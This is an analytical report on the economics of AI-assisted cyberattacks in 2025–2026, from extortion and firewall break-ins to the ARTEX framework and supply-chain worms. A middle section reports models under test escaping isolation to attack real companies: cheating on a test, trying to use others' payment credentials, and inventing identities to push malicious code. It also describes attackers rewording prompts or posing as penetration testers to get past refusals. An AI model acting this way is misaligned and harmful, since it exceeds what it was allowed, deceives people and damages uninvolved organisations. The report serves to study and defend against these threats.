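Criminals need to recover the cost of their attacks. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described one who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic wrote in November that the intrusions began with compromised remote-access connections and that a human directed the work throughout.

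AI saved labour here too but, unusually, it also affected M. Claude went through the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this use of language models a few weeks before Anthropic found the operation. How much M fell is unknown, since victims may not pay what is demanded, and a criminal still has to launder whatever they do pay.

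Anthropic called this criminal sophisticated, so the case is weak evidence about beginners. A better example of a beginner in the same report is a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write working versions without Claude and charged other criminals $400 to $1,200 for them.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud company AWS, describes the best-documented case of a low-skilled attacker. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, about 15 a day. Some of the firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices.

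The attacker logged in to firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak or reused passwords, without using any vulnerability in the firewalls. The attacker then entered the networks behind them and, in several organisations, stole the complete database of employees' logins. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which is a common preparation for ransomware. AWS reports no ransom, so it isn't clear that the campaign earned anything.

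The attacker used at least two commercial language models to plan the attacks and write the tools. AWS thought this much custom software would normally point to a well-funded development team. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, AI cut the one-off cost of preparing the campaign, and the attacker spread the remaining cost over hundreds of devices.

The models gave the attacker technically accurate instructions, but the attacker lacked the skill to adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against machines that had been updated or had the relevant connections closed. The attacker usually moved on from well-defended networks.

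Moving on to another target makes sense when attempts are cheap. An attempt that costs $500 and works 5% of the time costs $10,000 per success. If an attempt costs $5, the attacker can succeed only once in 2,000 attempts and still pay $10,000 per success. A low success rate then no longer protects the weakest organisations, because attackers can afford to try them all, though it still protects any one organisation that does the basics well.

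The 600 devices were themselves security products, and a second login check would have kept this attacker out. Most of AWS's advice, such as taking management pages off the internet and changing default passwords, takes staff time but no new subscription. A case like this could help identity firms sell more login checks, but it gives customers little reason to buy another firewall.

Another case falls somewhere between espionage and extortion. Trend Micro, a security vendor, used leaked conversations with an AI agent to trace a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026. The agent helped at every stage from the first break-in to the spread through the network, and some of the intrusions ended in data theft. Compromising six bodies in nine days is fast for a group working entirely by hand, but the operators may have prepared for months.

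### Missing evidence and familiar techniques

Several security researchers doubted the GTG-1002 story when it came out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Anthropic also named no victims, though it said it had shared information with the authorities and the organisations affected. The evidence may therefore exist, but outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred the model's autonomy partly from its speed of several operations per second. A person typing each command couldn't work that fast, but ordinary scanning software can be fast too, and speed doesn't show how useful the work was.

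AWS's account is the easiest of these to trust, and it describes the least impressive attacker. AWS published the addresses of two machines the attacker used, and it could quote the attacker's plans because the attacker had left them on a server open to anyone.

All these cases became public because somebody could see the attackers' work. Anthropic had access to its customers' accounts, while AWS, Dream and Trend Micro obtained files or conversations. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave much less evidence. The published cases may therefore understate how many attackers use AI, and they probably overrepresent careless ones.

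Beaumont's other objection was that the techniques were old and existing products already detect them. Anthropic agrees about the techniques, since it says that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. This is a good argument against calling the campaign a technical breakthrough, but a weak one against the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper, because AI could make familiar attacks cheaper without introducing new techniques.

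Familiar techniques are fairly good news for security firms, because products that detect an intruder's behaviour should keep working when the intruder is an AI model. AWS says lists of known malicious files help little against attackers who use the same legitimate tools as professional testers, and it recommends watching for unusual logins and movement inside the network. Endpoint and identity firms sell products that do this.

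Microsoft's threat researchers concluded in March 2026 that people still chose the targets and goals in the AI-assisted attacks they had seen. Thomas said much the same about Taiwan, and it was also true of GTG-1002. But choosing a target and approving an attack can take minutes, and a campaign that needs a person for ten minutes of every four hours is nearly as cheap as an autonomous one. The human role matters more for who can run these attacks than for their cost, because an operator who can't tell a real result from an invented one, or who gets stuck when the plan fails, gains less from the same model.

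### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, AI developers and AISI discovered that models under test had attacked real organisations. These incidents are evidence of what models can do to real companies without a human directing them, but they don't belong with the crimes above because nobody was trying to steal or spy.

The disclosures began on July 21, when OpenAI said that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Other developers then checked their own records.

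| Tester | Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems in January |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target and took user data |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
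| Meta | Not named | Broke into another company |
| Google | Gemini | Broke into three companies in May |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code |

Anthropic first found three of its four cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, the models had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Meta's incident had a similar cause, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

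Google's case became public only in September, though an outside security firm had run the test in May and told Google about the incident at the end of July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Google had decided it didn't need to tell the public. Google had been one of the few AI laboratories with no such lapse on record, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

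The three Anthropic models in the first review used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unprotected pages. Anthropic tried to warn the three victims and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Some real companies evidently aren't much harder to break into than AISI's undefended test network.

The models also kept going for a long time, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run in Anthropic's four incidents. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to find money for the phone number, including other people's payment credentials, but they all failed. It eventually found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number. The repository's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, a security company's scanner had installed it and leaked logins,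 which the model used to get into the company's database. This is only one run, but the model's success at breaking in and failure to get money fit the view that M will be slower to fall than C.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions. Nine of these were by Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs, and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

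Whether the models could tell that their targets were real affects how easily criminals could misuse them. In July, Anthropic blamed the test set-up, since the models had treated real companies as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic (2026) changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the conduct as biased reasoning and recklessness. GTG-1002's operators got an earlier model to attack by telling it that it was taking part in a security test, and these incidents suggest that the same story could still work.

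The testers had removed the classifiers that a criminal using a commercial model would face, which are separate filters that block suspected hacking. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Investors took the disclosures as good news for security firms, whose shares rallied, but AI companies own the filters that would have stopped these attacks.

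## The autumn 2026 attacks on technology firms

In October and November 2026, several technology firms told their customers about break-ins that the firms or the press linked to AI. *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists Chainalysis, Chainstack, OpenCode, Warp and WorkOS. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds Northflank and Trigger.dev. Most of these firms sell tools to programmers or cryptocurrency businesses. The firms differ widely in how much they have revealed about what AI did.

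OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, gave the least evidence of an AI attacker. In mid-October, attackers broke into an older system and affected 1.4% of the users of its online console, where some users store their keys to paid AI services. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), developers then reported charges they hadn't authorised. The company called this a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model. If so, the attackers wanted access to AI, but that doesn't mean they used AI to break in. OpenCode didn't explain how they got in, and sceptics called it an ordinary breach.

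An attack on a supplier to Warp, another maker of AI coding tools, exposed Warp users' agent logs. The company's chief executive estimated that it affected about 1% of users, or roughly 8,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) repeats a report that the attack looked like the work of "an agent swarm".

Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure for other companies, also tied its breach to AI agents. The attacker got in through a test server that still had its default keys, according to Observatorio Blockchain's *Así fue el ataque con IA que expuso datos de clientes* (2026). From there, the attacker reached a production database, which may have exposed customers' names and email addresses, according to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026).

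### ARTEX

Some of these cases involve ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems to find their weaknesses. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the steps. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a commercial version were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reported a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet between June and late November, nine in ten of which first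 appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Attackers adopted earlier testing tools such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, argues that they are adopting ARTEX much faster.

The FBI found that attackers mostly connect ARTEX to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable and don't refuse when the user describes the job as a penetration test. Some attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a backup service sold by ConnectWise and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

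The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. But the six groups that Microsoft names in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) are experienced. They include China's Salt Typhoon and North Korea's Onyx Sleet, and Microsoft says they use the tool to speed up work they already did. So there is good evidence that ARTEX lets existing attackers do more, but less evidence that it has created many new ones. The low-skilled attacker in the AWS case also had good tools, but got stuck when a network differed from the plan.

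The FBI's alert includes some good news for endpoint firms. In at least one intrusion, endpoint protection blocked the agents' attempts to reach the central servers that control the company's logins. Agents also listed machines that didn't have CrowdStrike's software, which gives customers a reason to protect every machine they own.

The WorkOS breach turned out to be an accident. WorkOS sells login software to other companies, and on November 2 it said that an intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework to reach its sales and support records. Four days later, in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), it explained that the intruder was an ARTEX agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher came forward and deleted the data, and an independent forensics firm confirmed the account. The incident resembles the escapes at Anthropic,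 Google and Meta. Any count of AI attacks that relies on the first announcement would include this accident.

The agent had guessed a predictable password on an internal tool that should not have been reachable from the internet. WorkOS admitted that stronger controls would have prevented or limited the damage. The company noticed the intrusion only on October 30, five days after the agent first got in, when an employee saw unusual activity in a connected system.

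### Chainalysis

The breach of Chainalysis did the most visible damage of the five. The company traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces, regulators and financial companies, and has more than 1,500 customers.

| Date | What Chainalysis disclosed | What it took offline |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | An outsider had entered its systems that month and seen users' names, email addresses and roles. It had no evidence of stolen login details. | None reported |
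| November 2 | A precaution during the investigation | Reactor, its investigation tool, and Data Solutions |
| November 4 | The names, usernames, password hashes and live tokens of all users had been open to the attacker. Someone had also intercepted some customers' passwords. | Its transaction and address screening services, and the login page |
| November 5 | A plan to start restoring the screening services for customers who supplied trusted internet addresses | Reactor and Data Solutions stayed offline, with no date for their return |

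A password hash is a scrambled version of a password, which an attacker can sometimes turn back into the original. A stolen live token is worse, because it shows that a user has already logged in and may let an attacker into the account without a password. In its first statement, Chainalysis (2026) said it had found no sign of access to tokens. Five days later, it told everyone to reset their passwords, but it took the login page offline forty minutes after one of its emails to customers, so they couldn't reset them.

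Martin (2026), in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving 'agentic' techniques*, notes that Chainalysis never explained how exchanges should check payments for money laundering while its screening service was down. The break-even condition leaves out the outage's harm to customers because it counts only what the attacker earns. Chainalysis hasn't named an attacker or mentioned a ransom, so the attacker may have earned nothing. The company says it has no evidence that anyone read its investigations or altered its data.

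Chainalysis said the intruder used "offensive agentic techniques" but never explained the phrase. As Martin points out, it also never said outright that an AI agent caused the breach. A company that has lost its customers' data has a reason to mention an industry-wide rise in AI attacks, since it makes the breach sound less like its own fault. The claim may still be true, but customers can't check it.

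### From a leaked password to stolen data in five minutes

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code and then publish the code by mistake. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX in August 2026 to search public code on GitHub for such credentials. The agents logged in with what they found and took further actions inside the victims' systems. In at least one case, The Hacker News reported, an agent took five minutes to go from searching code to copying data out of a Microsoft service that stores passwords and keys. Microsoft said the agent had logged in to dozens of applications at several organisations.

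Microsoft owns GitHub and sells security products, so it sees a lot of this activity and also profits from concern about it. The five-minute case is its most striking, and the typical time may be much longer. Attackers were getting faster before ARTEX existed. According to a CrowdStrike report summarised by TechBriefly (2026), intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. CrowdStrike called this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one 2025 case, data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

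Speed matters with a leaked password because the owner may cancel it at any moment. Suppose that owners cancel a leaked credential after L hours on average, and that the chance of cancellation is the same in every hour. The chance that it still works after t hours is then

e^(−t/L).

The figures below are invented. They compare a person who takes eight hours to find and use a credential with an agent that takes five minutes.

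| Average time until the owner cancels it | Chance it still works for the person | Chance it still works for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14% | 98% |
| 3 days | 89% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99% | almost 100% |

Against a careful owner, the agent is seven times as likely as a slow human to succeed, so speed raises p, the chance that an attempt works. Speed makes almost no difference when the owner is careless, as WorkOS was when it left its tool open for days. A slow human could have got in just as easily.

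Parallel work helps attackers more against careless owners, because there are so many of them. The security firm GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in one type of configuration file on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend an hour exploring each working credential would cost about $318,000. Agents could do the same for about $2,500 if each credential cost $1.19 to explore, the price AISI paid for a full run on its simulated network with DeepSeek V4-Pro. To cover the exploration, each credential would then have to bring in a little over a dollar instead of $150. It would also have to cover the cost of turning the access into money (M).

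Some stolen credentials also have a low M. A thief can use a key to an AI service immediately, or sell the access, without laundering a ransom. The hosting company Railway will pay $740,000 over stolen AI keys, according to a headline in Observatorio Blockchain.

An attacker who finds a new software flaw may be the only person who knows about it, and can take weeks to build a reliable exploit. But anyone can find passwords and keys in public code, so attackers with the same tools compete for them. If enough attackers search GitHub with agents, each will find less, and defenders can run the same search and cancel the passwords and keys first.

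Most attackers already had cheaper ways to break in than software exploits, and the autumn attacks suggest that AI is making those methods cheaper too. MeriTalk reported that 82% of detections in CrowdStrike's 2025 data involved no malicious software, because intruders moved through trusted systems. Todd writes in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that ARTEX users also often log in through access the victim had already granted.

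More recent campaigns have been larger. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent that was looking for cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained them at two other companies.

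A five-minute attack leaves little time for a person to read an alert and respond. Products that automatically cancel suspicious logins should therefore gain, while services that rely on analysts to read each alert first may lose. But as with the FortiGate break-ins, many of the most useful fixes need no new product.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool. Chainalysis, which was also breached, said its breach was unrelated.

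The AI tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

The break-even condition supports Segal's view that the thieves didn't need cheap AI labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing such a theft costs $10 million and one attempt in twenty succeeds. The thieves would spend $200 million per success, about 3% of what they took. If AI cut that cost by 90%, their profit before laundering would rise by only about 3%. A government that can take billions in one theft could already afford to pay skilled people for months. Cheaper hacking matters far more to an attacker who expects $20,000 from a victim.

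Segal's argument is limited because a group could have used AI to prepare interviews or write messages without leaving evidence. The theft is also still relevant to AI, because an AI tool that can act inside a company is one more thing to attack, and companies are adding such tools quickly. Security firms can sell new products to protect these tools whether or not attackers use AI themselves. CrowdStrike said that Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year, although that is less than 2% of the company's total.

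### "Almost half" of attacks

On December 2, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told CNBC that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, points out that nobody has independently verified Kurtz's figures.

Kurtz didn't define "assisted". The word could cover an attack in which an agent ran the whole intrusion, a criminal asked a chatbot to fix some code, or a model translated a fraudulent email. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, agents might run 50, and attackers might use AI to write tools in another 150 and only to word messages in 250 more. The AI-assisted share would then be 5%, 20% or 45%, depending on the definition.

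Kurtz's figure depends just as much on what counts as an attack. In September, Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told SiliconANGLE that the company had followed about 26 groups using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Those were about 9% of the more than 280 named groups CrowdStrike tracks. If each of the 26 attacked nine targets for every one that each of the other 254 attacked, they would account for 48% of all attacks. Kurtz's figure could therefore be correct even if fewer than a tenth of groups used agents and most of their attempts failed. The number of groups using agents has probably grown since, because ARTEX spread widely between September and December.

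CrowdStrike decides what counts, based on the attacks it sees on its customers' machines and the groups it follows. This could also lead to undercounting, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email may leave no sign of it, whereas ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic that investigators can recognise.

CrowdStrike gains when customers believe the threat is growing. In the quarter it had just reported, net new annual recurring revenue rose 58% to $419 million, and Kurtz credited "tailwinds". He also described long waits for incident response, which is harder to explain as marketing because CrowdStrike's margin on professional services fell. Meyers was more sober in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), saying that AI tools had found no new types of vulnerability and were doing what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets. He said existing defences work against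 these tools.

Anthropic, which develops AI models, studied attackers who used AI and found that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. These attackers increasingly used AI inside networks they had already entered, and less of the growth came from routine work such as writing malicious code. The study covers only attackers who use AI, so it doesn't show what share of all attacks they carry out.

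### Has total harm risen?

Nobody has published an official total for the autumn attacks. The FBI did not name victims or give a number of incidents in its December 5 warning, according to ThreatRoundup. The bureau's yearly totals of reported losses usually appear the following spring. Chainalysis publishes the best-known estimates of ransom payments, also once a year. Any increase in harm from ARTEX, which came out in July, won't show up in a full-year official figure until 2027.

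Counts of large breaches from earlier in 2026 are not clear evidence of AI's influence. The site Hackmageddon, cited in *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), linked a single extortion group, ShinyHunters, to more than half of the confirmed "mega-breaches" through the end of May. ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data on 275 million users of the teaching platform Canvas, about 4,000 times as many people as in the South Korean ARTEX campaign. The medical-technology firm Stryker needed about three weeks to recover from a data-wiping attack by a group linked to Iran. Alspach sees many signs of growing AI use, but a few capable groups did much of the damage, as they had before.

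The number of victims has probably risen, since one campaign reached 400 organisations and incident-response teams are struggling to keep up. But that number is a poor measure of harm, because the extra victims of cheaper attacks tend to be small. The Binance theft was worth as much as 252,000 thefts of $25,000. Any total of 2026 losses that includes it will therefore depend heavily on a single attack that, as far as anyone has shown, owed little to attackers' use of AI.

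## Malicious software packages and breached suppliers, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who breaks into organisations one at a time pays for every attempt, even when AI agents do most of the work. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. Programmers build much of their software from free packages downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Their build systems often fetch new versions automatically, so anyone who can publish an update to a popular package can run code on thousands of machines within hours.

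### How the cost spreads over the victims

If an attacker spends a fixed amount F on breaking into the supplier and writing the malicious code, and the attack infects n organisations, the hacking cost per victim is F/n, since infecting one more costs almost nothing. F/n replaces C/p in the break-even condition because n counts only successful infections.

The invented amounts below compare an attack that costs $50,000 to prepare with one that costs $5,000 because AI did most of the preparation. In both cases, making money from the attack (M) costs $15,000 per victim.

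| Organisations infected | Hacking cost each, without AI | Hacking cost each, with AI | Break-even prize, without AI | Break-even prize, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $25,000 | $16,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $100 | $16,000 | $15,100 |
| 2,500 | $20 | $2 | $15,020 | $15,002 |

Attacking through a popular package costs so little per victim that AI can save attackers almost nothing. AI could matter more for attacks through obscure packages and for people who lack the money or skill to prepare an attack.

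AI can play three roles in a supply-chain attack. It can help the attacker, for instance by writing the malicious code. The malware can use an AI tool on the victim's machine. Or the target can be AI software or an AI company, in which case the attacker may not have used any AI.

### Nx: malware that used its victims' AI tools

Nx is a free tool for building and testing software. Its maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), gives a timeline of the August 2025 attack on it. On August 21, the maintainers added an automated check that contained a security flaw. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening and they removed the check the next day, but it survived in old branches of the code. On August 24, an attacker used it to steal the token that let the project publish on npm. Two days later, the attacker published eight malicious versions of the main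 package in about two hours. The registry removed them roughly four hours after the first one appeared.

The malware collected login tokens and posted them publicly on the victims' own GitHub accounts. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, from the cloud-security firm Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked this way. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 systems. The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 11,168 working secrets in them.

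The malware also looked for AI coding tools on each machine (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q) and asked them to list files that might be worth stealing. StepSecurity (2025) called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. GitGuardian found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems but got its list from only 95. Wiz reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and that Gemini's default restrictions stopped almost a quarter of those sent to Gemini. The attackers reworded the request several times during the attack. A version that presented the job as an authorised penetration test led to refusals, although GTG-1002's operators had more success with a similar story a few weeks later.

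The Nx attack would have done almost the same damage without AI. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files the attackers copied with the help of AI. The attack as a whole leaked over 2,000, so the AI search accounted for about 5% at most. The attackers used ordinary methods to get the tokens that let them expose private code.

The attackers also did not need to hurry. Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the leaked files. If the chance of cancellation was the same in every hour, as assumed earlier, the average token would have lasted about ten days, and about 97% would still have worked for a person who took eight hours to use them. Most of the tokens stopped working only when GitHub cancelled them in bulk.

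### Shai-Hulud: a worm that needed no AI to spread

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself from victim to victim), appeared on npm in mid-September 2025. According to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the worm stole a developer's npm token, logged in as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next source. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm had infected more than 500 packages, including some published by CrowdStrike.

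The November wave was larger. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. SC Media reports that 3,760 of them still worked when GitGuardian checked.

The table adds the waves of 2026, with figures from Unit 42 (2026).

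| Date | Reach | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2025 | Over 500 packages | Probably phishing |
| November 24, 2025 | 796 packages | Compromised maintainer accounts |
| April 29, 2026 | 4 packages for SAP developers | Stolen or phished credential |
| May 11, 2026 | 373 versions of 169 packages in a day | Weaknesses in a project's build system |
| May 19, 2026 | 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour | A compromised maintainer account |
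| June 1, 2026 | 32 Red Hat packages | An employee's compromised GitHub account |

The worm follows fixed instructions and doesn't need a language model to publish hundreds of packages in an hour, so its speed alone doesn't show that the attackers used AI agents.

The main evidence that AI helped write the worm is Unit 42's conclusion, "with moderate confidence", that a language model had helped write a script in the September version. Unit 42 based this on the script's comments and emojis. The conclusion is plausible, but many programmers now use AI to write code, so traces of it are weak evidence of what an attacker could have done alone. Such traces are also easy to fake. In the spring of 2026, the attackers labelled some of their changes as Claude's work, which Unit 42 treats as impersonation.

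According to Unit 42, every Shai-Hulud wave before May 11 began with a stolen or phished credential, and the attackers used a compromised account again on May 19. The May 11 attack instead combined three weaknesses in a build system, none of which would have been enough alone, and reused a technique that had been publicly documented since March 2025.

Both explanations can be true, because a stolen credential gets the attacker in and AI saves work on the code. But the saving per machine is small. If the code took 40 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $6,000, or 86 cents for each of the 6,943 machines in the November wave. If AI cut the work to four hours, that would fall to 9 cents.

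AI may have a larger effect on who can attack. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that turning a published technique into a working campaign used to take real skill, and that language models have made it much easier. He was describing TeamPCP, the extortion group that security firms blame for the 2026 waves. But the group also had human help. In a message quoted by Pluto Security (2026), its leader credited "a good partner" with teaching the group how to attack code repositories.

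On May 12, the worm's source code appeared online, and TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. Publishing the code let anyone build a worm with almost no work. People expect AI to have the same effect, so any rise in copycat attacks after May is weak evidence of AI's influence.

Whether a worm grows depends on how many further packages each poisoned package leads to. Call that number R:

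R = d × q × k,

where d is the number of machines that install the package before someone removes it, q is the share of those machines that hold a working publishing token, and k is the number of new packages each token can poison. The worm grows if R is above 1. In the November wave, investigators found about nine machines per package. If q were 5% and k were 3 (both guesses), R would be about 1.3. Halving d would bring R down to about 0.65, and the worm would die out.

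Similarly, GitHub added a three-day delay to Dependabot, its tool for fetching updates automatically, in late July 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported. A user who had waited three days would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx. The delay is free for customers, and other registries and package tools added support for similar delays this year.

### LiteLLM and Mercor: AI as the target

LiteLLM is a free Python package that connects programs to more than 100 language models. Dream Group's *TeamPCP* (2026) reports that it has over 95 million downloads a month. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from the security firm Aqua Security, on March 19, 2026, and then tools from Checkmarx, which sells code scanning. Berri AI, which makes LiteLLM, ran Trivy in its build system and traced the compromise of LiteLLM to it, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM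 on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* (2026).

On March 24, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM within 13 minutes. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) reports that researchers at FutureSearch noticed about an hour later, because a mistake in the malware had crashed their system. If everyone follows the three-day delay before installing a new version, no user's machine will crash and reveal the malware, so someone has to examine new packages during the wait. That work could go to security firms or to AI.

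The malware spread widely in that first hour or so. The security firm CloudSEK found that it had taken cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, as KrebsOnSecurity reported, and OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds a count of 434,000 software pipelines. The security vendor Aviatrix (2026) counts over 1,000 organisations for the group's whole campaign, fewer than CloudSEK found for LiteLLM alone. The two firms probably define a victim differently, since a company that installed the package wasn't necessarily broken into afterwards.

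Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies and was valued at $10 billion, confirmed a breach at the start of April, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes, including source code and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, Alger (2026) writes in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*. The gang Lapsus$ claimed to have the data, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. Dream Group reports that Lapsus$ works with another gang, TeamPCP, on extortion.

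After the breach, Meta stopped working with Mercor, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) attributed the breach to malware in LiteLLM, which it described as a "code scanning tool", though that description fits Trivy rather than LiteLLM.

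Nobody has shown that the attackers needed AI for any of this. The Mercor breach carries the "AI" label only because the victim was an AI company, and the LiteLLM attack carries it because the package is AI software. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents counts both. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) explains that the attack involved "an AI-related software package". The monitor has at least four entries that stem from this one attack, including one for the lawsuits, so a chart of AI incidents based on it would show four events where criminals had poisoned one package. (Attackers also quickly exploited a separate flaw in LiteLLM, which had nothing to do with the malicious versions.)

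TeamPCP would probably have used its stolen access on other packages if LiteLLM hadn't existed. The campaign also reached Telnyx, three days after LiteLLM, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The AI boom contributed by making LiteLLM popular, and a package that connects to many paid AI services tends to run where many valuable keys are stored.

The attack went through Trivy and Checkmarx's tools, which are meant to find vulnerabilities. They made good entry points because they run inside many companies' build systems. Code scanning was already the security product AI could most easily replace, and some customers may now decide to run fewer scanners.

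### Vercel and Klue: stolen access to connected services

In the next two cases, the attackers abused one online service's permission to access another. When an employee connects an app to a Google or Salesforce account, the app receives an access token that works without a password.

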